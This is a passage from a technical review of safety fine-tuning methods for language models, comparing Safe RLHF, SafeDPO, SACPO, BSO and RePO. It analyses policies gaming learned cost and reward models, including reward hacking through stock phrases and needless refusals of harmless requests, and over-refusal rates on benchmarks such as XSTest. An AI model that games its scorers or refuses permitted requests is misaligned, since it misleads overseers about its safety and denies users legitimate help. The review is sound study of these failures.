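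They tested the method on a reproduced Alpaca-7B with about 27,000 training pairs, and trained Safe RLHF from the same starting point with its official code. The first two columns of results come from the unified reward and cost models. Learned helpfulness is scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness scores 10.

| Policy | Learned helpfulness | Safe, by learned cost | Helpfulness, by GPT-4 | Safe, by GPT-4 |
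|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.00 | 45.5% | 4.25 | 53.0% |
| DPO on helpfulness rankings | 10.00 | 37.6% | 4.32 | 43.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness rankings | 0.52 | 75.7% | 6.69 | 83.8% |
| DPO, keeping only pairs with a safe winner | 9.08 | 49.8% | 5.43 | 58.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% | 7.68 | 96.6% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.9% | 8.14 | 100.0% |

None of the three plain DPO baselines came close to Safe RLHF on safety. Each uses one ordering, but none makes full use of both the helpfulness and safety labels. Removing pairs with a harmful winner barely helped, because the policy never learned that a safe answer beats a more helpful but harmful one. SafeDPO without its margin is the closest method to plain DPO on a combined ordering, and Kim and colleagues report that it already matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness and safety.

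Adding a margin of 10 to DPO on harmlessness rankings raised its share of safe answers from 76.8% to 93.9%, so the paper understates the margin's effect on the other baselines when it calls it modest. The margin supplies the safety labels that the rankings lack, much as the classification term did for Dai and colleagues' cost model.

Five people also rated answers to 100 test questions. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, which is effectively a tie. SafeDPO's training took about 23 minutes, compared with almost ten hours for Safe RLHF, including the time to train its two scorers.

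The strict rule led SafeDPO to refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes innocent questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill someone in a video game, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 3.2%. On the unsafe prompts, all of SafeDPO's answers were harmless, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, use the same flipping and dropping rule but replace the loss with a family of alternatives, of which SafeDPO's is one. Their preferred version gives each pair a gradient weight of

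$$W = \frac{\rho^{1+\alpha} + \rho^{-\alpha}}{4}$$

where $\alpha$ controls amplification. For a pair with one safe and one harmful answer, $\rho = e^{C_0 - u}$, where $C_0$ is the safety penalty and $u$ is the safe answer's lead in implied reward. SafeDPO's weight can't exceed 1, but this one has no upper limit. At the published settings of $C_0 = 30$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, it starts at about $10^{15}$, while a pair of two safe answers starts at 0.5. Taken literally, the safety pairs would drown out the helpfulness pairs early in training, although the researchers limit the overall size of each update.

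They compared BSO with Safe RLHF, stepwise DPO and SafeDPO on models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. BSO had the best combination of learned helpfulness and safety at both sizes, and DeepSeek-V4 rated it highest for both helpfulness and safety on the larger model. They chose the penalty and amplification from sweeps on the smaller model and describe no similar search for the other methods, so some of BSO's lead could come from tuning. Helpfulness and safety both collapsed when $\alpha$ was 0.6 or higher, so dropping the cost model doesn't remove the need to choose how strongly safety should count.

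### Helpfulness first, then safety

Wachi and colleagues tested their stepwise method, SACPO, against Safe RLHF's released Beaver models. Starting from the same Alpaca-7B, they used $\beta = 0.1$ for the helpfulness step and tried four safety weights in the second step. GPT-4 compared each policy with the starting model, on benign prompts for helpfulness and red-team prompts for harmlessness. Beaver-v1 is the fairest comparison, since Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 were trained on more and better data.

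| Policy | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Stepwise DPO, safety weight 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Stepwise DPO, safety weight 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| Stepwise DPO, safety weight 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Stepwise DPO, safety weight 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |

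With a weight of 2, stepwise DPO was as harmless as Beaver-v1, and its helpfulness win rate was about 13 points higher. With a weight of 4, it beat Beaver-v1 on both. Raising the weight from 4 to 10 lowered helpfulness without improving harmlessness.

The standard deviations reported in this table are about a point or less, but they only measure how much GPT-4's verdicts varied when it judged the same answers three times. With only 83 red-team prompts, the choice of prompts adds a standard error of four to five points. The harmlessness difference between weights of 4 and 10 is therefore noise, but the 11-point lead over Beaver-v1 at a weight of 4 is less likely to be.

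The results also support the theory that the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Training on safety first with $\beta = 0.01$ and then on helpfulness with $\beta = 0.1$ should give the same ideal policy as the last row of the table. The model trained this way had win rates of 67.2% on helpfulness and 80.7% on harmlessness, within sampling error of that row.

### Why the prompts matter

Wachi and colleagues used separate prompts to avoid a bias in GPT-4's helpfulness ratings. When a user asks for something dangerous, GPT-4 tends to treat a harmful answer as unhelpful, so a safer policy also wins on helpfulness. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one model answered a request for the best scams by listing eight, while another declined and suggested legal ways to make money. Across three sets of judging instructions, GPT-4 gave the list 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness and the refusal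 at least 8.

The bias can reverse which type of DPO training appears more helpful. On Kim and colleagues' test questions, many of which invite harm, GPT-4 rated DPO on harmlessness more helpful than the starting model 65% of the time and less helpful 14% of the time. For DPO on helpfulness, the figures were 38% and 23%. On Wachi and colleagues' benign prompts, helpfulness training had a win rate of 79.2%, compared with 60.5% for harmlessness training.

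Human ratings showed the same trade-off when raters were told to ignore safety while judging helpfulness. Raters called 86.8% of the starting model's answers helpful, compared with 49.9% for SafeDPO and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. GPT-4 had ranked the starting model last.

Kim and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting only questions to which both models gave safe answers. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO's win rate on helpfulness fell from 84.5% to 62.1% against DPO, and from 65.9% to 59.7% against Safe RLHF. Some advantage remains, but most of the questions are still ones where a good answer redirects the user, so the result doesn't show that SafeDPO writes better recipes or code.

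The same caution applies to DeepSeek-V4's helpfulness scores for BSO, and to Dai and colleagues' GPT-4 comparisons with the blended model and the fixed weights, which used the same red-team prompts for both goals. Some of the helpfulness gains in those comparisons may have been gains in safety. The caution applies less to Xu and colleagues' results, because they used a reward model trained on helpfulness rankings. Iterative DPO scored low on that model even though almost all of its answers were safe.

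### Evidence that Safe RLHF exploited its scorers

Kim and colleagues scored their policies with two sets of models. The first was Beaver-v1's released reward and cost models, which have nearly the same data, architecture and settings as the ones their own Safe RLHF run trained against. The second was the unified models. Safe RLHF had by far the best helpfulness and harmlessness scores with the first set, but SafeDPO beat it on both measures with the second.

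Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in learned cost was real. For each cost model, the table shows how far each policy's average cost fell below the starting model's.

| Policy | Fall on Beaver-v1's cost model | Fall on the unified cost model | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 12.8 | 4.4 | 34% |
| SafeDPO | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| DPO on harmlessness rankings | 5.0 | 3.9 | 79% |

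The two cost models may use different units, so a share below 100% doesn't necessarily mean exploitation. But the two DPO policies, which were never trained against either model, give nearly the same conversion rate between those units. At that rate, Safe RLHF's score on the unified model should have fallen by about 10 points, but it fell by less than half that.

The helpfulness ranking reverses in a similar way depending on the reward model. Beaver-v1's reward model scored Safe RLHF about twice as high as DPO on a scale from 0 to 10. The unified reward model scored Safe RLHF less than half as high as DPO.

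The exploitation mainly affected how safe the answers were rated. Beaver-v1's cost model scored 91.3% of Safe RLHF's answers below zero, meaning safe, and the unified model scored 89.0% below zero, but the two models' scores differed in how far below zero they were. GPT-4 and the human raters also found the policy very safe, so a policy can exploit its cost model and still become much less harmful.

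This is stronger evidence than a win rate because it compares the learned scores with scores from models that weren't used in training. The unified models aren't fully independent, though, so the true gap could be larger. The size of the effect may also be specific to this run. Kim and colleagues used a smaller batch than the original, and across three random seeds the average unified cost had a standard error of 0.63 for Safe RLHF and 0.13 for SafeDPO. *MidPO* (2025) reports that its researchers couldn't reproduce Safe RLHF because of the compute required and because the data wasn't fully open.

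The result doesn't show that two scorers are easier to exploit than one, because both DPO policies were trained without reinforcement learning and the difference could come from training against any scorer. Scoring Xu and colleagues' single-score PPO policy with its own reward model and with human raters would help settle the question.

### DPO can over-optimize too

DPO trains only on recorded answers, so it can't search for new answers that a cost model scores too low. But its implied reward is still learned, and it can be wrong about answers outside the data.

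Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach through a reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that other policies minimize it too. Suppose a starting model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero, and the data contain only a preference for the first over the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that meets this condition and gives the third answer a probability of 0.9 has the same DPO loss as one that always gives the first. PPO's KL penalty rules that policy out. Real language models give every answer some probability, but in a small simulation DPO still raised the probability of an answer that wasn't in the data, from 0.11 to 0.23.

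DPO has no separate proxy score to plot, but its implied reward can serve as one. Averaged over the policy's own answers, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This score is zero at the start and rises as the policy moves further from its starting point, whether or not the change is an improvement. Exploitation in DPO then means that the policy keeps moving but a judge's ratings stop improving. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating the implied reward as the proxy and the DPO policy as the best policy for it.

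On that definition, the rise and fall in quality that Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 was exploitation. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven KL strengths. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for gold scores also fitted the win rates. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem, and the implied reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was a weak indicator of the policy's quality.

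Wachi and colleagues' results contain a similar case on safety data. They trained a model on safety, then on helpfulness with four KL penalty strengths. At the two strongest penalties, the policy won 67.2% of helpfulness comparisons with the starting model. At a tenth of the strongest penalty, it won only 42.8%, so pushing harder on helpfulness made the answers less helpful than the starting model's.

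Later work has made DPO more robust but has not fully settled the matter. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that with $\beta = 0.01$, all but one of the earlier remedies it tested still over-optimized. Its own method, which reweights the training data, did not over-optimize and kept the trained model much closer to the starting model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) offers a theoretical guarantee, assuming preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and true rewards have an upper limit.

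Combined orderings don't fit that assumption. The rule always ranks a safe answer above a harmful one, but with bounded rewards the Bradley-Terry model always gives the worse answer some chance of being preferred. On these pairs, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is useful if the policy learns what makes an answer harmful, but if it learns that safe answers tend to sound like refusals, it will refuse too often. That could partly explain SafeDPO's 12.4% refusal rate on harmless prompts.

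## How are cost models gamed?

A policy games a cost model when it reduces the learned cost by more than it reduces harm as rated by an independent judge. It might produce harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, or make safe answers score as even safer, for example by refusing harmless requests. Of two studies that compared Safe RLHF's cost model with outside judges, one found it too lenient and the other found it far too strict. Differences in prompts and thresholds probably explain much of the conflict. The clearest evidence of gaming comes from an experiment with hand-written rewards, in which refusing often received a higher reward than answering.

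### The same policies, rated by two judges

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared their own method, RePO, with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise DPO method from Wachi and colleagues. RePO penalizes each harmful answer instead of the average cost. They rated the policies with both Beaver-v1's cost model and GPT-4o. The cost model counts an answer as safe if its cost is zero or lower, and GPT-4o counts it as safe if it rates the answer above 5 out of 10. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

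| Starting model | Policy | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Gap (points) | Growth in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | 43.99% | 23.74% | 20.3 | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | 39.4 | 19.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% | 21.2 | 1.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | 24.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before training | 41.59% | 21.98% | 19.6 | – |
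| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | 30.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.73% | 24.95% | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | 22.9 | 3.3 |

The Alpaca-7B results look like exploitation. The gap nearly doubled for Safe RLHF, which trained against this cost model, but hardly changed for SACPO, which trains on preference pairs without a cost model. The cost model rates Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, while GPT-4o gives the opposite ranking. On Llama3.2-3B, however, SACPO's gap grew almost as much as Safe RLHF's, even though SACPO had no cost model to exploit.

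The two judges also rated answers to different prompts. The cost model scored answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. GPT-4o judged answers to 100 prompts from that set and about 400 from four other datasets, where Peng and colleagues thought the cost model might be inaccurate. Some of those prompts were much harder for these policies, such as a request for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. On physical-safety prompts like this one, GPT-4o rated only 22% of Safe RLHF's answers safe. The gap between the two judges' ratings could therefore grow because a policy learned to be safe on familiar prompts but not on these, even if it hadn't exploited the cost model.

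Peng and colleagues report GPT-4o's verdicts on the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts separately. Using only those verdicts makes the comparison fairer, although the cost model's figures still cover the whole test set.

| Policy | Alpaca-7B: safe, by GPT-4o | Growth in gap | Llama3.2-3B: safe, by GPT-4o | Growth in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | – | 37% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 81% | 13.6 | 73% | −0.9 |
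| SACPO | 69% | 15.7 | 35% | 14.1 |
| RePO | 94% | 6.1 | 86% | 0.9 |

On these prompts, both judges rate Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, and the gap grows most for SACPO with both starting models. With 100 prompts, each growth figure has a standard error of roughly six points, so the figures for Safe RLHF and SACPO on Alpaca-7B are too close to distinguish. SACPO's gap can't come from training against the cost model, but it could come from errors in the preference data that SACPO and the cost model both learned from.

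A simple account of exploitation doesn't easily explain RePO's results. RePO trained against the same cost model as Safe RLHF and reached a lower average cost (−13.85 compared with −12.50 on Alpaca-7B), yet the gap between the cost model's safety rate and GPT-4o's grew much less. One possible reason is that RePO's penalty stops once an answer's cost reaches zero, so the policy gains nothing directly from making a safe answer look safer. The gap also had less room to grow, because if GPT-4o rates 94% of answers safe, the cost model's rate can be at most six points higher.

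Tuning may have mattered too. Peng and colleagues scaled down the reward signal in their RePO runs. They write that careful scaling stops policies from producing "meaningless text" that scores well, which suggests they had seen gaming, though they give no examples. They list no such scaling for their own Safe RLHF run on Llama3.2-3B, which also had a lower learning rate.

A table of safe rates can also miss exploitation like that in the SafeDPO experiments, where the two cost models differed mainly in how far below zero they scored Safe RLHF's answers.

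### Scores that follow keywords

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the Safe RLHF cost model has the opposite fault of reacting to alarming words regardless of what an answer means. The paper gives that model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as harmful, and compares them with scores from its own cost model.

| Prompt | Answer | Safe RLHF cost model | New cost model |
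|---|---|---|---|
| Good ways of killing time at the airport | Suggests reading and music | 0.586 | 0.018 |
| How forensic investigators detect poison | Describes laboratory methods | 0.598 | 0.02 |
| How to crush the competition at a bake sale | Suggests recipes and flyers | 0.724 | 0.419 |
| How citizens in a dystopian story could evade surveillance | Suggests codes and private networks | 0.839 | 0.994 |
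| A good place to commit a murder | Refuses | 0.985 | 0.076 |

Human labellers marked the surveillance answer unsafe, but the Safe RLHF cost model gave it a lower score than the refusal to help with a murder. No threshold could therefore classify both correctly. The examples don't show how common such errors are.

A policy trained against a keyword-sensitive cost model could lower its cost by dropping alarming words while keeping the harmful content, or by avoiding harmless topics that need those words. In one example from the paper, the Safe RLHF policy answers a question about money laundering by warning that it is illegal, then explains how to do it. Beaver-v1's answer about murder weapons has a similar mixture. But the paper doesn't report the cost of the money-laundering answer, so the warning may not have lowered it.

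The new cost model starts from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,500 prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. They deliberately included sensitive terms in some of the safe examples. They then ran the Safe RLHF policy and their own on 1,000 prompts, scored the answers with both cost models, and had people check the answers that each cost model passed.

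| Answers from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Safe, by human verdict | Harmful, by human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF policy | New | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| New policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| New policy | New | 898 | 842 | 56 |

At least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers were safe, so its own cost model rejected at least 628 safe answers. Despite this strictness, about 8.5% of the answers it passed were harmful, only slightly below the new model's 9.2%. The new model passed eight times as many answers. Harmful answers with the lowest costs are a particular concern, because training makes low-cost answers more likely.

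The new cost model may also have been gamed a little. If every answer it rejected was harmful, it missed 72 of the Safe RLHF policy's 286 harmful answers (25%) and 56 of the 158 from the policy trained against it (35%). Training would then have reduced the total number of harmful answers, but mainly by removing those the model could detect. Some rejected answers were probably safe, however, so the real miss rates could differ.

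The researchers also used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Their score gives 70% of the weight to the harmless prompts. On the Safe RLHF policy's answers, the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07, the new model 0.91 and human judges 0.89. On the new policy's answers, the scores were 0.32, 0.96 and 0.92, in the same order.

A cost model can only pass or reject an answer, so these scores probably reflect how many answers each model passed. If so, a model that passed everything would score 1, and the test would detect excessive strictness but not leniency. The new model was slightly more lenient than the human judges. It passed 412 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers, while the judges passed 400, and it passed 434 of its own policy's answers, while the judges passed 416.

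### Can rankings push a safe answer above zero?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* offers a mathematical explanation for the strictness. When two answers are both safe but one is slightly more harmful, the ranking term in the Safe RLHF loss raises the cost of the more harmful answer, while its safety label lowers it. According to the paper, $K$ answers have $K$ labels but $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so the rankings eventually outweigh the labels.

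To illustrate, the paper fixes the safer answer's cost at −0.9. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the other answer's cost $C$ settles where the two effects balance:

$$N\big(1-\sigma(C+0.9)\big) = K\,\sigma(C)$$

A cost of 0.1 requires about 1.95 comparisons per label. Five answers supply ten comparisons and five labels, or two comparisons per label, which is just enough to push a safe answer's cost above zero.

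But the Safe RLHF loss includes a label term for each answer in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. Setting $N = K$ in the equation gives a cost of −0.45, which is below zero. At a cost of exactly zero, the label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5, and a comparison with an answer whose cost is below zero pushes it up with a strength of less than 0.5. Rankings between safe answers therefore can't push a safe answer's cost above zero unless the training code counts each label only once. A neural network can still misclassify safe answers for other reasons, such as noisy labels.

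A second example in the paper has an error. It reports a loss of 12.2 for two answers that the cost model has ordered correctly, because the calculation puts the safe answer where the formula expects the more harmful one. With the answers in the right places, the loss is about 0.44.

The concern is better founded for a cost model that learns from rankings alone, like the one in Dai and colleagues' ablation.

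### Too lenient or too strict?

Peng and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model passed 90.58% of its own policy's answers, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports 9.4%. Xu and colleagues' results and the SafeDPO experiments support the higher figure, as both put the share at about 90%.

Harder prompts could explain part of the difference, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a similar result on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF project's own test data. The cost model flagged all 534 harmful answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. All of Dai and colleagues' full cost models scored above 84%. A smaller cost model that Peng and colleagues trained on the project's data reached 85.99%.

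The most likely explanation is a difference in the model version, the threshold or the score conversion. Peng and colleagues used the released Beaver-v1 cost model with its raw scores and a threshold of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* doesn't name a version or explain how it converted raw costs to a scale from 0 to 1. A sigmoid, the usual conversion, would turn a cost of zero into 0.5 and a cost of −12.5, the average Peng and colleagues measured for Safe RLHF, into about 0.000004. Yet four plain refusals among the examples in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* have scores between 0.79 and 0.99. A policy trained with a cost model that scored refusals this high would have little incentive to refuse.

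If the conversion put the real border between safe and harmful answers above 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 would catch nearly all the harmful ones but also reject many safe ones, as happened in the 1,000-example test. An unusual prompt format could also have distorted the scores. Both explanations are guesses, but anyone with the released model could check them by publishing its raw costs for the 466 safe answers.

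The evidence that the cost model is too lenient is also weaker than it first appears. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the cost model passed a smaller share of Alpaca-7B's answers than GPT-4o did before Safe RLHF training, and a share about ten points larger afterward. GPT-4o was also instructed to reward helpfulness, as in Dai and colleagues' instructions, so it may mark down some harmless answers. The keyword evidence doesn't depend on the threshold, as long as the conversion kept the scores in order, and it is the part of the criticism most likely to be correct.

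### What changed when researchers replaced the cost model

In its main comparisons, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaced both the cost model and the adaptive multiplier. Its policy trains with a fixed penalty weight of 20, which applies only when the average cost in a batch exceeds the limit. Human judges compared this policy with others on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), with ties counted as half a win.

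| Opponent | New policy's helpfulness win rate | New policy's harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| SACPO | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO | 57.4% | 51.3% |

The new policy beat SACPO on harmlessness 554 times and lost 509 times, a lead small enough to be chance. By the paper's count, 919 of the new policy's answers and 922 of SACPO's were safe on the same prompts. The new policy was more helpful, but SACPO was about as safe without a cost model.

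The researchers trained policies with each combination of cost model and objective to separate the effects of the two changes. They tested the policies on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts that an outside group compiled. Human judges and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, rated the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, by human verdict | Safe and helpful, by human verdict | Safe, by WildGuard |
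|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing the objective alone raised the human-judged safe rate by 10.5 points, and changing the cost model alone raised it by 14. Changing both raised it by 34.5, about ten points more than the two separate gains combined. The researchers saw the same pattern on their own prompts, where the full method reached 93.6%. WildGuard and the human judges never differed by more than four points, so the improvement is unlikely to depend on which judge was used.

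The paper's other tests provide weaker evidence. On 120 jailbreak prompts, 106 of the new policy's answers were rated safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the ratings came from the cost model used to train the new policy. In five conversations that gradually led toward a harmful request, the new policy failed in two and Safe RLHF in three. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 80 prompts and kept the one with the best combined score, an expert rated 73 of the answers selected from the new policy both safe and helpful, compared with 44 from Safe RLHF.

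The new cost model is a classifier, an approach Dai and colleagues had tried with less success. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer classifier started from a safety-trained chat model and learned from examples chosen to correct keyword errors. But those training examples can't be the only reason for its accuracy, because it classified 97% of the 1,000 test cases correctly when the researchers retrained it on the Safe RLHF project's data instead.

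### Refusing as the cheapest way to lower cost

A policy can exploit a cost model while appearing cautious by refusing harmless requests. A refusal is safe in response to almost any prompt, and the policy can produce one without understanding the request. Suppose a harmless medical question has a useful answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −6. Training on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost favours the refusal whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.75. Learned cost falls by four points, but a judge would see no reduction in harm because both answers are safe.

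*Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes a milder version. With a fixed penalty weight of 30, its cost model rated every answer safe, including answers to jailbreaks, but helpfulness dropped sharply. The researchers chose a weight of 20 to reduce this effect.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem in models that answer questions about images. They used hand-written rules instead of a learned cost model, so the incentives are easy to see. Their simplest reward had these values:

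| Type of prompt | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Refusing a prompt scores better on average than answering it whenever the probability that the prompt is risky is above one third. The main training set had 415 harmless prompts and 234 risky ones, so a policy that always refused would average 0.12 points, and one that always answered would average -0.12. With the ambiguous prompts added, always refusing would average 0.72 points and always answering almost zero. A separate penalty of 0.01 per word further favored short refusals.

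Yao and colleagues tracked the training reward alongside ratings from a much larger judge model that was not used in these training runs. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the reward rose while the judge's rating fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. The judge classified 42.6% of the trained model's answers as reward hacking, which included needless refusals, stock phrases and irrelevant replies. In most of the settings they highlight, hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen during training, which suggests that training created new failures as well as preserved old ones.

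Larger models hacked less, but at 32 billion parameters the judge still classified 18.3% of answers as hacking and rated 54.9% worse than the starting model's. Yao and colleagues then changed the reward so that models no longer benefited from refusing ambiguous prompts, and added points for words that matched a reference answer. The hacking rate fell to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest.

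They next rewarded the policy for mentioning objects in the image and penalized it for words that appeared in neither the image description nor the reference answer. Hacking rose by two to three points at every model size, because the policy could name objects without using them in its reasoning. In a separate task about charts, a large model judged whether the answer relied on the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports the worry that policies can exploit cost models that are sensitive to keywords.

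Over-refusal also occurs without a cost model. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, trained models with DPO on about 260,000 general examples and varying amounts of safety data. Increasing the safety data from 20,000 to 60,000 examples raised Llama-3-8B's safe rate on their hardest test from 70.9% to 77.6%, but its average score on general knowledge, reasoning and coding tests fell from 67.3% to 59.8%. They call this "over safe" and attribute it to excessive refusal, but they don't report refusal rates alongside these scores, and the model may also have lost ability. With 14,000 safety examples, chosen more carefully, and a modified form of DPO, the safe rate reached 90.2% and the average test score was 67.9%.

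Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a model on harmful prompts with a reward for safe answers. They mixed in harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness so the model would not learn to refuse everything. They note that teaching models to reason about safety before answering only partly reduces over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested reasoning models on 500 harmless requests and found that, with an earlier method called R2D, models refused many harmful requests but also substantially more harmless ones. With the paper's own method, models still refused some harmless requests.

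Safe RLHF doesn't appear to have collapsed into refusal. In the SafeDPO experiments, it refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts than SafeDPO, which has no cost model. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, human judges counted 221 correct non-refusals among the Safe RLHF policy's answers to 250 harmless prompts, so it refused at most 11.6% of them. Both studies tested finished policies, and neither reports how the learned cost on harmless prompts changed during training. A cost that kept falling as refusals became more common would be direct evidence that the policy was gaming the cost model by refusing.

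## How can errors pass through the constraint and the multiplier?

Harmful answers can get past the constraint even when the cost model is accurate, because Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. That average also sets the multiplier, so errors in the cost model change how strongly training penalizes harm. If a policy remains harmful, the cost model may be giving wrong scores, the average may be hiding individual harmful answers, or the multiplier may be swinging instead of settling. Researchers have proposed remedies for the last two problems, but all of them rely on a learned cost, so none can correct a cost model that is wrong.

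### An average can hide harmful answers

Peng and colleagues call the problem with averages "safety compensation" and illustrate it with two prompts. The answer to the first has a cost of −10, and the answer to the second has a cost of 5. The average, −2.5, meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. Both costs are correct, so this isn't exploitation.

A stricter limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If every safe answer has a learned cost of −10 and every harmful one has a learned cost of 5, a limit of zero allows up to 67% of answers to be harmful. The limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds still allows up to 47%. Exploitation makes this worse. If the policy learns a phrase that lowers the learned cost of its safe answers from −10 to −15 without making them safer, the limit of −3 allows up to 60%.

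To look for compensation during training, Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, where its average cost started above, near and below the limit. They used five random seeds for each set and counted the harmful answers, meaning those with a cost above zero, in each batch of 128. Near the end of training, about a third of each batch was still harmful under Safe RLHF, compared with a few answers under their own method, RePO. When a policy already met the average limit but gave harmful answers nearly half the time, Safe RLHF made it no safer. This is expected from the design, because the multiplier falls once the average cost meets the limit, and training then favours helpfulness.

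These counts come from the learned cost model, so they don't show how many answers a person would call harmful. Peng and colleagues also chose the prompts to create the three starting conditions. The effect was smaller on the ordinary test set, but it remained. Their Safe RLHF run on Llama3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.92, well below zero, yet the cost model rated 23% of its answers harmful.

### Penalizing each harmful answer

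RePO, short for Rectified Policy Optimization, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[R] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big]$$

In the two-prompt example, the costs become 0 and 5. Their average is 2.5, so the policy now exceeds the limit. It can meet the limit only if no answer has a cost above zero.

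In practice, RePO trains the policy on reward alone for answers with a cost of zero or less, and on $(\text{reward} - \lambda \cdot \text{cost})/(1+\lambda)$ for answers with a cost above zero. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises by the learning rate times the average rectified cost, up to a cap. With the published learning rate of 0.1, the two-prompt example would raise $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.25. The multiplier can never fall, because a rectified cost is never negative.

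Peng and colleagues treat RePO's better safety ratings from GPT-4o as evidence for rectification, but its scaled-down reward may have contributed too.

Rectification removes the incentive to make safe answers look safer, but it makes some errors more damaging. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of −1, RePO trains on that answer for helpfulness alone, whereas Safe RLHF would still push its cost down. False alarms are also a problem, because if the cost model keeps rating some harmless answers above zero, $\lambda$ will keep rising until it reaches the cap.

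*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectified penalty, but it averages the costs before rectifying them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\; 0\big)$$

Here $d$ is the limit itself and $\lambda$ is fixed. With a limit of zero, two answers with costs of −10 and 5 would incur no penalty, because their average is below zero. The paper acknowledges that its method enforces safety only on average, and argues that limiting the cost of every answer would make training brittle.

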